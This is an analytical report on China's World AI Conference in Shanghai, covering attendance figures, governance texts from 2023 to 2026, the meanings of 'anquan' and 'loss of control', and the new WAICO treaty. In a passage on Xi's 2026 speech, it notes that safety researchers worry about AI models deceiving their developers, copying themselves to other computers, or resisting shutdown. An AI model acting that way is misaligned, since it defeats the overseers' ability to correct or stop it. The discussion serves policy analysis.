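# China's World AI Conference and its proposals for global AI governance

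## What the World AI Conference is and how it became a diplomatic event

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is an annual conference and trade exhibition on artificial intelligence, held in Shanghai since 2018. Several central ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Association for Science and Technology and the Shanghai city government organise it. It began as a showcase for Chinese AI companies. Since 2024 it has also included a diplomatic event, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, where officials from other countries discuss how the world should regulate and share the technology. The Chinese government has used the conference to publish its own proposals, including the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 (the Action Plan). It has also used it to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body whose agreement 29 countries signed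 in July 2026.

Chinese leaders describe this work as a service to the world, and above all to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Outside analysts tend to see it as a bid for influence. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, that Beijing intends to compete with the United States through open models and industrial use of AI, and hopes to win the Global South's support for that effort. Both descriptions could be true. It is harder to tell whether the conference has changed what governments or AI developers do.

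### Inside the event

Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, attended the 2026 conference and wrote about it in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Sacks found a packed exhibition hall in temperatures above 100°F, with most visitors crowded around the humanoid robots. The start-up Moonshot AI, whose new model was alarming policymakers in Washington that week, had a rather bare booth and a prize draw for free use of its models. Government officials and academics gave the leadership speeches in a building across the street. In the smaller forums, speakers discussed whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) should have legal status, whether each humanoid robot needs an identity number from manufacture to disposal, and whose technical standards apply when agents from two countries deal with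 each other.

The event extends beyond those two buildings. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 takes AI beyond conference halls* (2026) advertised three sites across the city, including one with a working car production line and another with robot combat and robot-dog races, as well as walking routes past 24 landmarks. Investors could view nearly 180 start-up projects. The 2026 edition also included an academic conference led by the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, which accepted 57 of 282 papers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026).

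Much of the diplomacy happens out of public view, in dozens of bilateral and multilateral meetings that delegations hold on the side. About 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the 2026 High-Level Meeting, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The public exhibition, where families watch robots box, is effectively a separate event from the meetings where ministers sign treaties, so large crowds at the exhibition are not evidence of diplomatic success.

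### From trade fair to summit

The conference grew out of industrial policy. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai published its own measures to carry out the plan that October, and the first conference followed in September 2018. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), a history of the event for the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, treats the conference as a direct result of the national strategy. The city's next action plan, for 2019 to 2021, supports that reading. It lists the conference among several "hub-type" platforms for drawing innovation resources to Shanghai from around the world. Officials welcomed foreigners mainly as investors, partners and talent.

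At the first conference, governance came up only in a letter from Xi Jinping, China's leader. He wrote that AI was an opportunity for development but would raise new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and that countries would need to work on these together. Early headlines focused on other topics. On 29 August 2019, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jack Ma of the e-commerce company Alibaba debated the future of AI on the opening stage. China Daily's *World AI conference kicks off in Shanghai* (2019) led with their debate. Most of the 2020 conference took place online because of the pandemic. During that conference, the city founded the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

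The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, became a partner in 2018, before the conference had a diplomatic meeting, and used the 2023 event to launch an alliance on AI in manufacturing. In 2024, the organisers added the High-Level Meeting and changed the event's English name to include it. Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, opened that edition, and the hosts issued a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Li returned in July 2025 and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. The Action Plan came out the same day, only days after the Trump administration had published its own AI plan, which centred on American dominance in the technology.

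Xi attended the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. *Xi Jinping to attend World AI Conference for first time* (Liu, 2026) interpreted the decision as a sign of how important Beijing now considers AI to economic growth, competition with other powers and the writing of global rules. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also attended. The day before, representatives of 29 countries had signed the WAICO agreement. At the time, China and the United States were preparing for their first official AI talks of Donald Trump's second presidency, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026).

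China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that Chen Jie, a vice-mayor of Shanghai, called the 2026 event China's first high-level diplomatic event in AI. That is a little odd, since the programme had included a "High-Level Meeting" for two years. But the rank of the people involved had changed. Xi first sent a letter, the premier later visited twice, and Xi then gave a speech in front of foreign heads of government.

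### The organisers' numbers

Nearly every figure on the size of the conference comes from its organisers, directly or through newspapers that repeat their announcements. For 2026, the organisers reported official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, 432 foreign speakers, over 400,000 visitors and 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended purchases. They had planned over 140 forums and held 158.

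A rough series for earlier years uses figures from the Shanghai news site Shine for 2018 and 2019. It also draws on Zhu's *WAIC closes with milestone project signings* (2023) and the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *World AI conference in Shanghai breaks records* (2024). The 2025 figures come from Zhu's *WAIC closes with record attendance, major AI announcements* (2025) and Zhang's *USD2.3 Billion of Deals Are Inked at WAIC 2025 in Shanghai* (2025).

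| Year | Visitors | Exhibitors | Intended purchases (billion yuan) | Investment in projects signed (billion yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 170,000 | – | – | – | Shine |
| 2019 | 240,000 | – | – | – | Shine |
| 2023 | 177,000 by the last afternoon | over 400 | – | – | Zhu |
| 2024 | over 300,000 | – | 15 | over 40 | Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce |
| 2025 | over 350,000 | over 800 | 16.2 | 45 | Zhu; Zhang |
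| 2026 | over 400,000 | 1,117 | 20.36 | over 40.9 | China Daily |

The event has clearly grown, but some of these numbers are uncertain. The 2025 figure is an estimate of visits, so it may count one person several times. It also dates from the close of the three-day conference, though the exhibition stayed open for a fourth day. The 2026 conference ran for four days, so if the 2025 estimate leaves out the extra day, daily traffic fell in 2026. Zhang gives 3.05 million visitors for 2025, almost nine times the other figure. This is probably a translation error, since Chinese uses units of ten thousand for large numbers and 305,000 would fit the rest of the series.

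Procurement groups tour the exhibition and state what they might buy, and the organisers add up the estimates. The resulting total measures intended purchases, not sales. The closing announcements for 2026 reported that this total grew 25 percent over the previous year, but not how much of the previous year's total became contracts. Investment in the projects that companies and the city signed at the closing ceremony has hardly changed since 2024, and was lower in 2026 than in 2025.

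The number of delegations matters most for diplomacy, but the categories counted change from year to year. PR Newswire's press release *WAIC 2019 Closes with $1.39 Bn Commitment* reported industry leaders from over 60 countries. The 2024 figure, over 50 countries and regions, mixed business people with delegations. For 2025, the Economic Information Daily's *Exploring AI's Deep Integration into Industry at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported representatives of more than 70 countries and regions, while Song and Chen's *WAIC2025* (2025) counted senior representatives of over 40 countries and international organisations. That last figure is the most comparable to the 102 counted in 2026, and by that comparison official attendance more than doubled in a year. Some increase is easy to believe, given that Xi was speaking and there was a treaty to sign. The 102 includes organisations, so the number of states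 was smaller.

Foreign speakers made up a little over a quarter of the 1,568 experts at the 2026 event. A month earlier, the Shanghai Municipal Government had promised over 1,400 "international guests" in *WAIC 2026* (2026), but this seems to have been the expected total of guests from China and abroad combined. Thome, citing the organisers, says the online audience grew from about 253 million viewers in 2020 to over 2 billion in 2024. Shanghai newspapers describe similar figures as views, which is far more plausible, since 2 billion viewers would be a quarter of humanity.

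### Who comes from the United States

American companies with business in China kept attending the conference after 2019, but fewer of them sponsored it. In 2019 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were "strategic partners", the top tier of sponsor, according to Silicon UK's 2023 article *US Firms Keep Low Profile At Shanghai AI Conference*. By 2023 the only American sponsor was the chip company Qualcomm, one tier down, and the main sponsors included Huawei and SenseTime, both under US sanctions. OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT the previous November, did not attend, according to Qu in *China's biggest AI conference kicks off this week*. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla sent people that year, and Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon did in 2025.

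Thome also describes a general decline in American representation. Speakers between 2019 and 2025 included Musk, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the British-Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Thome writes that none of these Western figures came in 2026, though Kissinger's absence is not evidence of a decline, since he died in 2023. Other prominent Western scientists did come. Richard Sutton gave a keynote at the main forum and Yoshua Bengio presented the UN's work on AI governance, according to Yicai's *WAIC Highlights Part Two*; both are Turing Award winners who work in Canada. Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry from the University of California, Berkeley, also took part. So did John Hopcroft, an American Turing laureate, according to the organisers' press release, WBOC's *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI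 Co-development*. Bill Reichert, an American venture investor, spoke at a youth side event, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Where AI meets Shanghai* (2026).

Thome's account therefore holds for American business leaders and former officials, who have some influence over US companies or policy, but not for scientists. The distinction matters for any claim about influence, because several leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are American. A professor can bring ideas home from Shanghai but has no authority over how OpenAI or Google tests its models.

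### The UN track and the word anquan

Governments also discuss AI with China at the United Nations. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies, here called the UN track. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts who assess the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it carries. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments and others exchange views. Neither can bind a state. The Chinese hosts backed both bodies and a central role for the UN in the closing text of the 2026 conference, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, published by Jiemian. They also emphasized capacity building, which means providing training, computing power, data, models and advice to countries that lack them. This overlap with the UN track makes the conference's influence hard to trace, because a government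 that takes up capacity building may have got the idea from the UN in New York or Geneva as easily as from the conference in Shanghai.

Translation is a further complication, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers usually use "safety" to mean that a system does not cause harm through its own faults, and "security" to mean that attackers cannot break into it or steal it. In Chinese policy texts, *anquan* often also includes social stability and control of online content. Translators have to choose an English word. The English version of the 2024 declaration refers to signatories maintaining AI "safety", while the 2026 statement refers to them balancing development and "security", and puts both criminal abuse of AI and human control over it under that heading.

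A researcher worried about loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts in ways its developers and users can no longer direct or stop, could sign such a sentence, and so could an official whose main concern is what chatbots write about the Communist Party. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing in DigiChina, finds that another favourite term, "controllability", is just as loose and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Two governments that endorse the same text about anquan may not have agreed on which danger to prevent.

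### What would count as an effect

Effects come in three grades. The weakest is repeated language, as when a foreign ministry borrows a phrase from a Chinese document or a summit communiqué includes one of its themes. A commitment is stronger: a government signs an agreement, promises money or joins an organisation, and would suffer some damage to its reputation if it backed out. Ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty it has signed, is a firmer commitment than a signature. The strongest effect is a change of conduct, as when a developer runs a safety test it would otherwise have skipped, a regulator holds back a product, or a ministry in a poorer country gets computing power and uses it. A prime minister's trip to Shanghai shows that the invitation was worth accepting, possibly for trade reasons that have little to do with AI, so attendance doesn't count as any of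 the three.

The conference deserves credit for a change only if the change came after it and would not have happened anyway. The first condition is easy to check and easy to meet, because organisers and exhibitors save up announcements for the week of the conference. Moonshot AI, for example, released its Kimi K3 model on the eve of the 2026 conference. The model drew attention around the world and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Moonshot may well have chosen the date with the conference in mind, but it had strong commercial reasons to release the model that summer anyway. The projects that Shanghai signs at each closing ceremony might also have gone ahead without the conference.

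The counterfactual test can seldom give a certain answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Xi's speech in July 2026, but some evidence can still help. If a law had been drafted or a company policy adopted before the conference, that counts against giving the conference credit. So does the same change among countries and firms that didn't attend. A new institution with its own staff and budget would count in the conference's favour if no government had been planning it before Li proposed it.

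## What the conference's governance documents say, from 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and July 2026, Chinese authorities issued seven texts on how the world should govern AI, six of them at the conference. Together they set out what China would like other governments to accept. No foreign government signed any of them. As far as the texts and the official summaries show, none comes with a deadline, a budget or a body to carry it out. The wording changed over those three years, most of all on risk, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke in public about losing control of AI.

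### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The conference produced its first governance text almost nine months later. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the Initiative the day Xi announced it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Initiative* (2023). China's ambassador to the United Nations then sent the text to the Secretary-General in a letter, which the UN published as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Such a letter puts a national position on record at the UN without negotiation or a vote. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) shows that Chinese officials submitted the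 same text to a UN science commission in November 2025, four months after the Action Plan, so they evidently still treated the Initiative as the basic statement of China's position.

The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has eleven paragraphs of suggestions. It says that suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey local laws, and that every country, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use the technology. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. This is presumably a complaint about American export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened that same week.

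One paragraph contains most of what an AI safety researcher would look for. It calls on governments to set up testing based on levels of risk, and on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Elsewhere, the English text is confusing because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". It says AI development must ensure "social security", which almost certainly means a secure society rather than pensions.

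Much of this wording returns in later documents. The 2024 Shanghai Declaration repeats a phrase about technology that people can review, monitor and trace, and the idea of managing AI in tiers according to risk appears in both 2025 and 2026. Two of the 2023 proposals do not return. The Initiative asked all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent with military AI, but the Shanghai Declaration, the Action Plan and the 2026 Chair's Statement do not mention military use. China had also supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI, but in 2025 it proposed a separate organisation based in Shanghai.

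### The Shanghai Declaration and its supposed signatories

The conference's own series of texts began on 4 July 2024 with the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Accounts differ on who issued it. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) credits the city. TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024) says Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, released it. The central government's website, gov.cn (2024), reports only that it was released at the conference. The city therefore seems to have been the formal issuer, presumably with Beijing's approval, since Premier Li Qiang opened the event and Chinese cities do not run their own foreign policy. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024), the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong writes that the declaration was meant to extend and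 implement the principles of the central government's Initiative.

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) had no signatories, although some accounts mention them. The full text contains no list of countries, companies or people. In the last paragraph, the issuers look forward to "positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments had not already signed. The wording makes the mistake easy because it uses the first person plural, as governments do in a summit communiqué, with phrases such as "we agree", "we resolve" and "we decide to jointly combat". Attending the conference that year did not commit a delegation to anything in the declaration.

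By contrast, 28 governments, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI safety summit of November 2023, according to Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*. In February 2026, 88 countries adopted a declaration in New Delhi, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Neither text is legally binding, but anyone can look up which governments agreed to the Bletchley text and hold them to it.

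The Shanghai text covers five subjects: development, safety, the governance system, public participation and quality of life. Its section on safety emphasises "data security and privacy protection", followed by hacking, disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime. The section on public participation commits to involving the public in decisions on AI through consultations and social surveys, but does not specify who would run them. A year later the Action Plan kept the general invitation to citizens to take part but dropped the consultations and surveys.

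### The Action Plan's 13 points

Li Qiang announced the Action Plan on 26 July 2025. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice by the American National Standards Institute, describes it as a roadmap with practical steps for implementing the Initiative. A commentary in China Daily (2025) called the plan "jointly initiated by China and global partners". The official English version, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names no partners and doesn't identify the "we" who put the plan forward and call on "all parties" to act. Calling the steps practical is also generous, because more than 20 sentences begin with "We need to" and none gives a date or assigns the task to a particular government or company.

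Seven of the 13 points (1 to 5, 7 and 9) deal with development and infrastructure. Under these points, countries should build data centres, networks and clean power, and agree on a common standard for computing power. They should put AI to work in factories, hospitals, schools and farming, starting with public services. They should also build open-source communities across borders, share technical documents, and set standards for how much energy and water AI may use. The call for openness covers only "non-sensitive" technology, and each state can decide for itself what is sensitive.

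Points 6 and 8 concern data and standards. The Action Plan calls for data to move in a way that is "lawful, orderly and free", wording that could support either allowing or blocking transfers across borders. The plan is more specific on standards. It backs existing international bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization, and gives industry a large part in writing technical rules, but it proposes no new standard of its own. ANSI's interest in this part is understandable, because manufacturers often follow technical standards that no law requires. If the plan does affect what companies do, standards are a likely way for that to happen.

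Point 11 calls for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance and supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Point 13 adds forums where companies, researchers and officials from different countries can talk. Neither point mentions the new organisation that Li proposed the same day. Point 12, on capacity building, encourages "leading countries in AI" to offer poorer ones infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. It also lists events to match AI suppliers with customers, which is ordinary trade promotion.

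Only point 10 is about safety, though seven others mention safety or security in passing. In six sentences, point 10 calls for "timely risk assessment" and a "risk testing and evaluation system", and for countries to share information on risks and threats and prepare for emergencies. It also calls for more research, including on interpretability (ways of working out how a model arrives at its answers), and for systems that trace AI services to prevent misuse. These are sensible headings for a safety policy, but they don't specify which dangers a developer should test for, what result would count as a failure, or whether a model that failed could be released.

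Differences between the translations add to the uncertainty. The official English heading of point 10 refers to AI "safety". An unofficial translation of the Chinese text, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has "security" instead. It describes the information that countries should share as "threat information", a common term in cybersecurity, where companies warn one another about hackers. A researcher reading the official version might expect laboratories to exchange results on dangerous behaviour by their models, which is a much bigger request.

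### Three agencies, a chair and a speech

In July 2026 three Chinese agencies each brought a paper to the conference. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, issued an AI cooperation plan with other government departments. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives as data, computing power, open source, applications, talent, standards, safety governance and AI for the common good. The commission released the plan along with ten success stories about Chinese AI projects abroad, the third such collection in three years.

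A trade newspaper's report, republished as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), gives more detail on the safety initiative, describing open platforms for sharing best practices and for international cooperation on AI safety. The last sentence of point 10 of the Action Plan makes the same proposal in nearly the same words. A year later, the commission was again recommending the platforms, and the report mentions none that had opened in the meantime. The summary in Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) adds platforms for industrial cooperation and support for AI agents, but gives no funding amounts or dates. The consultancy Trivium China, in *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), notes that the plan never names WAICO but reads it as a list of tasks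 for the organisation. If Trivium is right, WAICO is meant to carry out the plan, although the 28 other countries that signed the WAICO agreement had no visible part in writing it.

The Cyberspace Administration proposed a Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. Two agents from different companies or countries can do business only if each knows whom the other acts for and both use a common format for requests. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), the regulator wants countries to work together on technical interfaces, communication rules, ways of identifying agents, and infrastructure that doesn't tie users to one company. The initiative also covers cybersecurity, ethics, data transfers and help for developing countries. It is not binding, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace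 Administration and other parties proposed Global Cooperation Initiative* (2026) lists it as "under deliberation".

This proposal is narrower than the others, which makes it more useful. Engineers could write a standard for identifying agents, which they could hardly do for "AI for good". The proposal also follows domestic guidelines on agents, which the same regulator had issued with the development commission and the industry ministry by May 2026 (World Internet Conference, 2026). China would benefit if other countries adopted technical rules that its own companies already met.

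The third paper, on AI ethics, came out under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the paper calls for countries to act "in light of their national conditions" on ethics throughout an AI system's life and on tiered control of risks. It largely overlaps with the development commission's paper, perhaps because each agency wanted something of its own to release on the day the president spoke.

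The hosts also issued a 15-point Chair's Statement in the name of the whole conference. In diplomacy, a host can publish a chair's statement without every delegation's agreement, and the timing suggests that the hosts did so here. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) appeared shortly after 2 p.m. Shanghai time on 17 July, the opening day. Yet the version that Jiemian published uses the past tense to describe what the conference "noted", "recognized" and "stressed" at a meeting held from 17 to 20 July. Delegations may have seen a draft in advance, but discussions that had not yet taken place can't have shaped the text.

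The chair went further than earlier drafters in one respect, by addressing the companies that build the most capable models. Point 8 warns of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It tells leading AI companies to proceed with prudence, give large language models "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely. Point 9 says agents should have clear limits on what they may decide and a record of what they have done. In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University, sees a move from general principles to more concrete objects and praises the balance between development and security. The objects are more concrete than in 2025, but the duties are still vague, because a company could call almost any filter a guardrail.

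Of these texts, only Xi's speech that day includes both numbers and a time limit, and these concern aid to developing countries over the next five years. On governance, he offered four "observations" about innovation, security, cultural diversity and cooperation.

### From "human control" to "loss of control"

The language on risk did not grow steadily stronger between 2023 and 2026. On human control it weakened for two years and then recovered.

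| Text | Human control | Misuse | Trade and technology barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | AI "always remains under human control" | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime | Opposes monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | "Human decision-making and supervision" | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime | "Avoid technical barriers" |
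| Action Plan, July 2025 | "Controllability" as a general aim | "Misuse and abuse", no groups named | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI "always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" | "Abuses and malicious use", no groups named | Opposes "overstretching the national security concept" |
| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | AI "always remains under human control" | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime | Wants fair competition and stable supply chains |

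So when Xi insisted on human control in 2026, he was returning to the 2023 position. The complaint about other countries' trade restrictions follows the same pattern, sharp in 2023, mild in the next two texts and sharp again in Xi's speech. This may be because Xi can speak more bluntly than officials drafting a text meant to win foreign guests' approval. That would also fit the milder wording on trade in the Chair's Statement.

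Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The phrase "loss of control" appears in none of the earlier texts. He also asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, and to prepare laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He did not define either kind of risk. A Chinese article, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025), gives as an example of an inherent risk the black box problem, which is that even a model's developers cannot fully explain its outputs. Secondary risks would then be those that follow from the use of AI, such as fraud or lost jobs. The Chair's Statement uses a related term in asking for agents to have "endogenous security",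 where "endogenous" probably translates the same Chinese word, *neisheng*, as "inherent" does in the speech.

The idea had come up in Shanghai before Xi adopted it. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported that Li Qiang had warned in July 2025, in more general terms, that the world must weigh AI development against its security risks. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* records a more specific warning that month from Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, on AI. Zheng was worried that humans would lose control of AI systems able to improve themselves.

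Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had used the term at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati takes it to refer to AI systems that go wrong, and thinks the word "inherent" may reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves. But Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share international safety researchers' worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. One reason is an essay that the party's leading theory journal published the day before the speech. The essay treats human control as including the preservation of human judgment and power in an age of AI, which is a broader and more philosophical concern than a model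 that resists being switched off.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, focuses more on where safety came up in the speech. Chinese leaders used to mention it near the end of their remarks, if at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributes it to China's technical progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as someone else's problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the most advanced, a government that wants to lead on AI has to address other countries' worries. Lu leaves open whether the motive is sincere and whether action will follow.

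*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much more confident reading, that Xi was warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI is an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The memo's quotation runs two of Xi's sentences together, omitting words about developing AI for good and making "oversight and governance precise and effective". With those words restored, the sentence reads more like an instruction to regulators and less like a warning about losing control of AI. MIRI also has a reason to favour the stronger reading, since its memo aims to show that China wants to coordinate on the problem.

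Arcesati's caution fits the text better. A government would prepare laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response for nearly any hazard, from floods to financial panics. The documents don't mention a model deceiving its developers, copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown, which are the cases safety researchers usually have in mind. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank has acknowledged loss of control over very advanced AI as a risk, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Lu is still right that something changed, because once the president has used a phrase in public, Chinese officials and scientists can work on the subject under that name with much less political risk.

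### State sovereignty and individual rights

Yaqiu Wang, who writes on human rights in China, argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) that the Chinese proposals put the authority of states above the rights of the people who live in them. The Initiative obliges AI suppliers to obey the law of any country where they operate. The Chinese original, as Wang quotes it, goes further than the official English and also has suppliers "accepting" that country's legal jurisdiction. The Action Plan protects privacy and data security but contains nothing on freedom of expression or access to information. A government that censors its citizens could support the whole plan and could demand that foreign AI companies help with the censorship.

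The documents support Wang's point about the omissions. The Initiative mentions freedom and democracy among "humanity's common values", the Action Plan mentions the rights of women and children, and the Chair's Statement mentions those of workers, but no passage gives a person a claim against their own government. The promises to respect cultural diversity are similarly limited. The Chair's Statement and Xi's speech describe distinctive cultures as belonging to countries, which leaves out minorities within a country. Wang contrasts the Chinese government's language about diversity with its use of algorithmic systems to police minority communities. Johanna Costigan, also writing in DigiChina, gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to depend less on Chinese technology. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that in the name of diversity.

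Wang is less convincing in arguing that the framework gives little attention to anyone outside government. The Initiative, the declaration and the Action Plan all invite companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to take part, exchange views and share good practice. Wang could have made a stronger criticism by pointing out that the texts give these groups no means of holding a state to account.

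Defenders of the Chinese approach reply that many governments want a text without political conditions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Wang notes China did not sign, ties the technology to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government can endorse the Action Plan without changing any domestic law. Costigan thinks China's offer to protect countries from being left out of the AI economy probably matters more to those with no frontier AI laboratory, which is most countries. A speaker at a United Nations meeting cited an estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The speaker also warned against imposing uniform rules on regions with very different resources. At the 2026 conference, Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, said that the global system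 must not marginalise developing countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

This reply explains why the texts are attractive, but it doesn't answer Wang. The minister was asking for a place in the discussion, and a country can have one under rules that also protect free speech. Governments and their citizens may also want different things from such a text, and only governments send delegations to Shanghai. The omissions have little direct effect while the documents remain unsigned proposals. They would matter more in a treaty, and some of the language has already entered one. The WAICO agreement commits its members to a "people-centered approach", a phrase that Lingua Sinica, in *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), traces to the Initiative.

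## The World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to treaty

WAICO is the only product of the conference that foreign governments have signed. The signing ceremony took place less than a year after Li Qiang proposed the organisation, which is quick for a treaty. By November 2026 China counted 38 founding members. Only China and Russia are known to have consented to be bound by the treaty, and neither mentioned who would run the organisation or pay for it when announcing this.

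### From speech to signature

Li made the proposal on behalf of the Chinese government on 26 July 2025 in his speech opening the conference, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that day. The government was considering Shanghai for the headquarters but had not decided. Five days later, China Daily's *每日一词* (2025), a bilingual vocabulary column, explained the plan. The first aim it lists is to make the organisation a platform for matching supply with demand among China and other countries. This is much closer to the trade promotion in point 12 of the Action Plan than to writing rules.

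Xi Jinping presented the idea on 1 November 2025 at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. The forum's 21 members include the United States and Japan. Xi told the summit that the organisation would supply "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). At least five APEC members have since signed: Brunei, China, Indonesia, Russia and Vietnam. On 17 June 2026 the Chinese government presented a white paper on global governance in general. Xinhua reported around the same time that China was stepping up preparations for WAICO and would welcome all parties.

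Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names five of the foreign signatories: deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan; Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs; and a Kremlin deputy chief of staff from Russia. Brazil's minister for management and innovation in public services, Esther Dweck, also took part, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

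TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) noted that no country had formally announced before that day that it would join. The negotiations seem to have taken place in private, so outsiders can't tell how much other governments shaped the text. China proposed the body, will host it and had 29 signatures within twelve months, so it probably wrote the first draft and most of the final text.

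Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and diplomats already posted to Beijing signed for the other six. Seven signatures in one day, most of them by embassy staff, suggest a deadline for joining as a founder, though the ministry does not mention one. By 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members, so at most one country signed after July.

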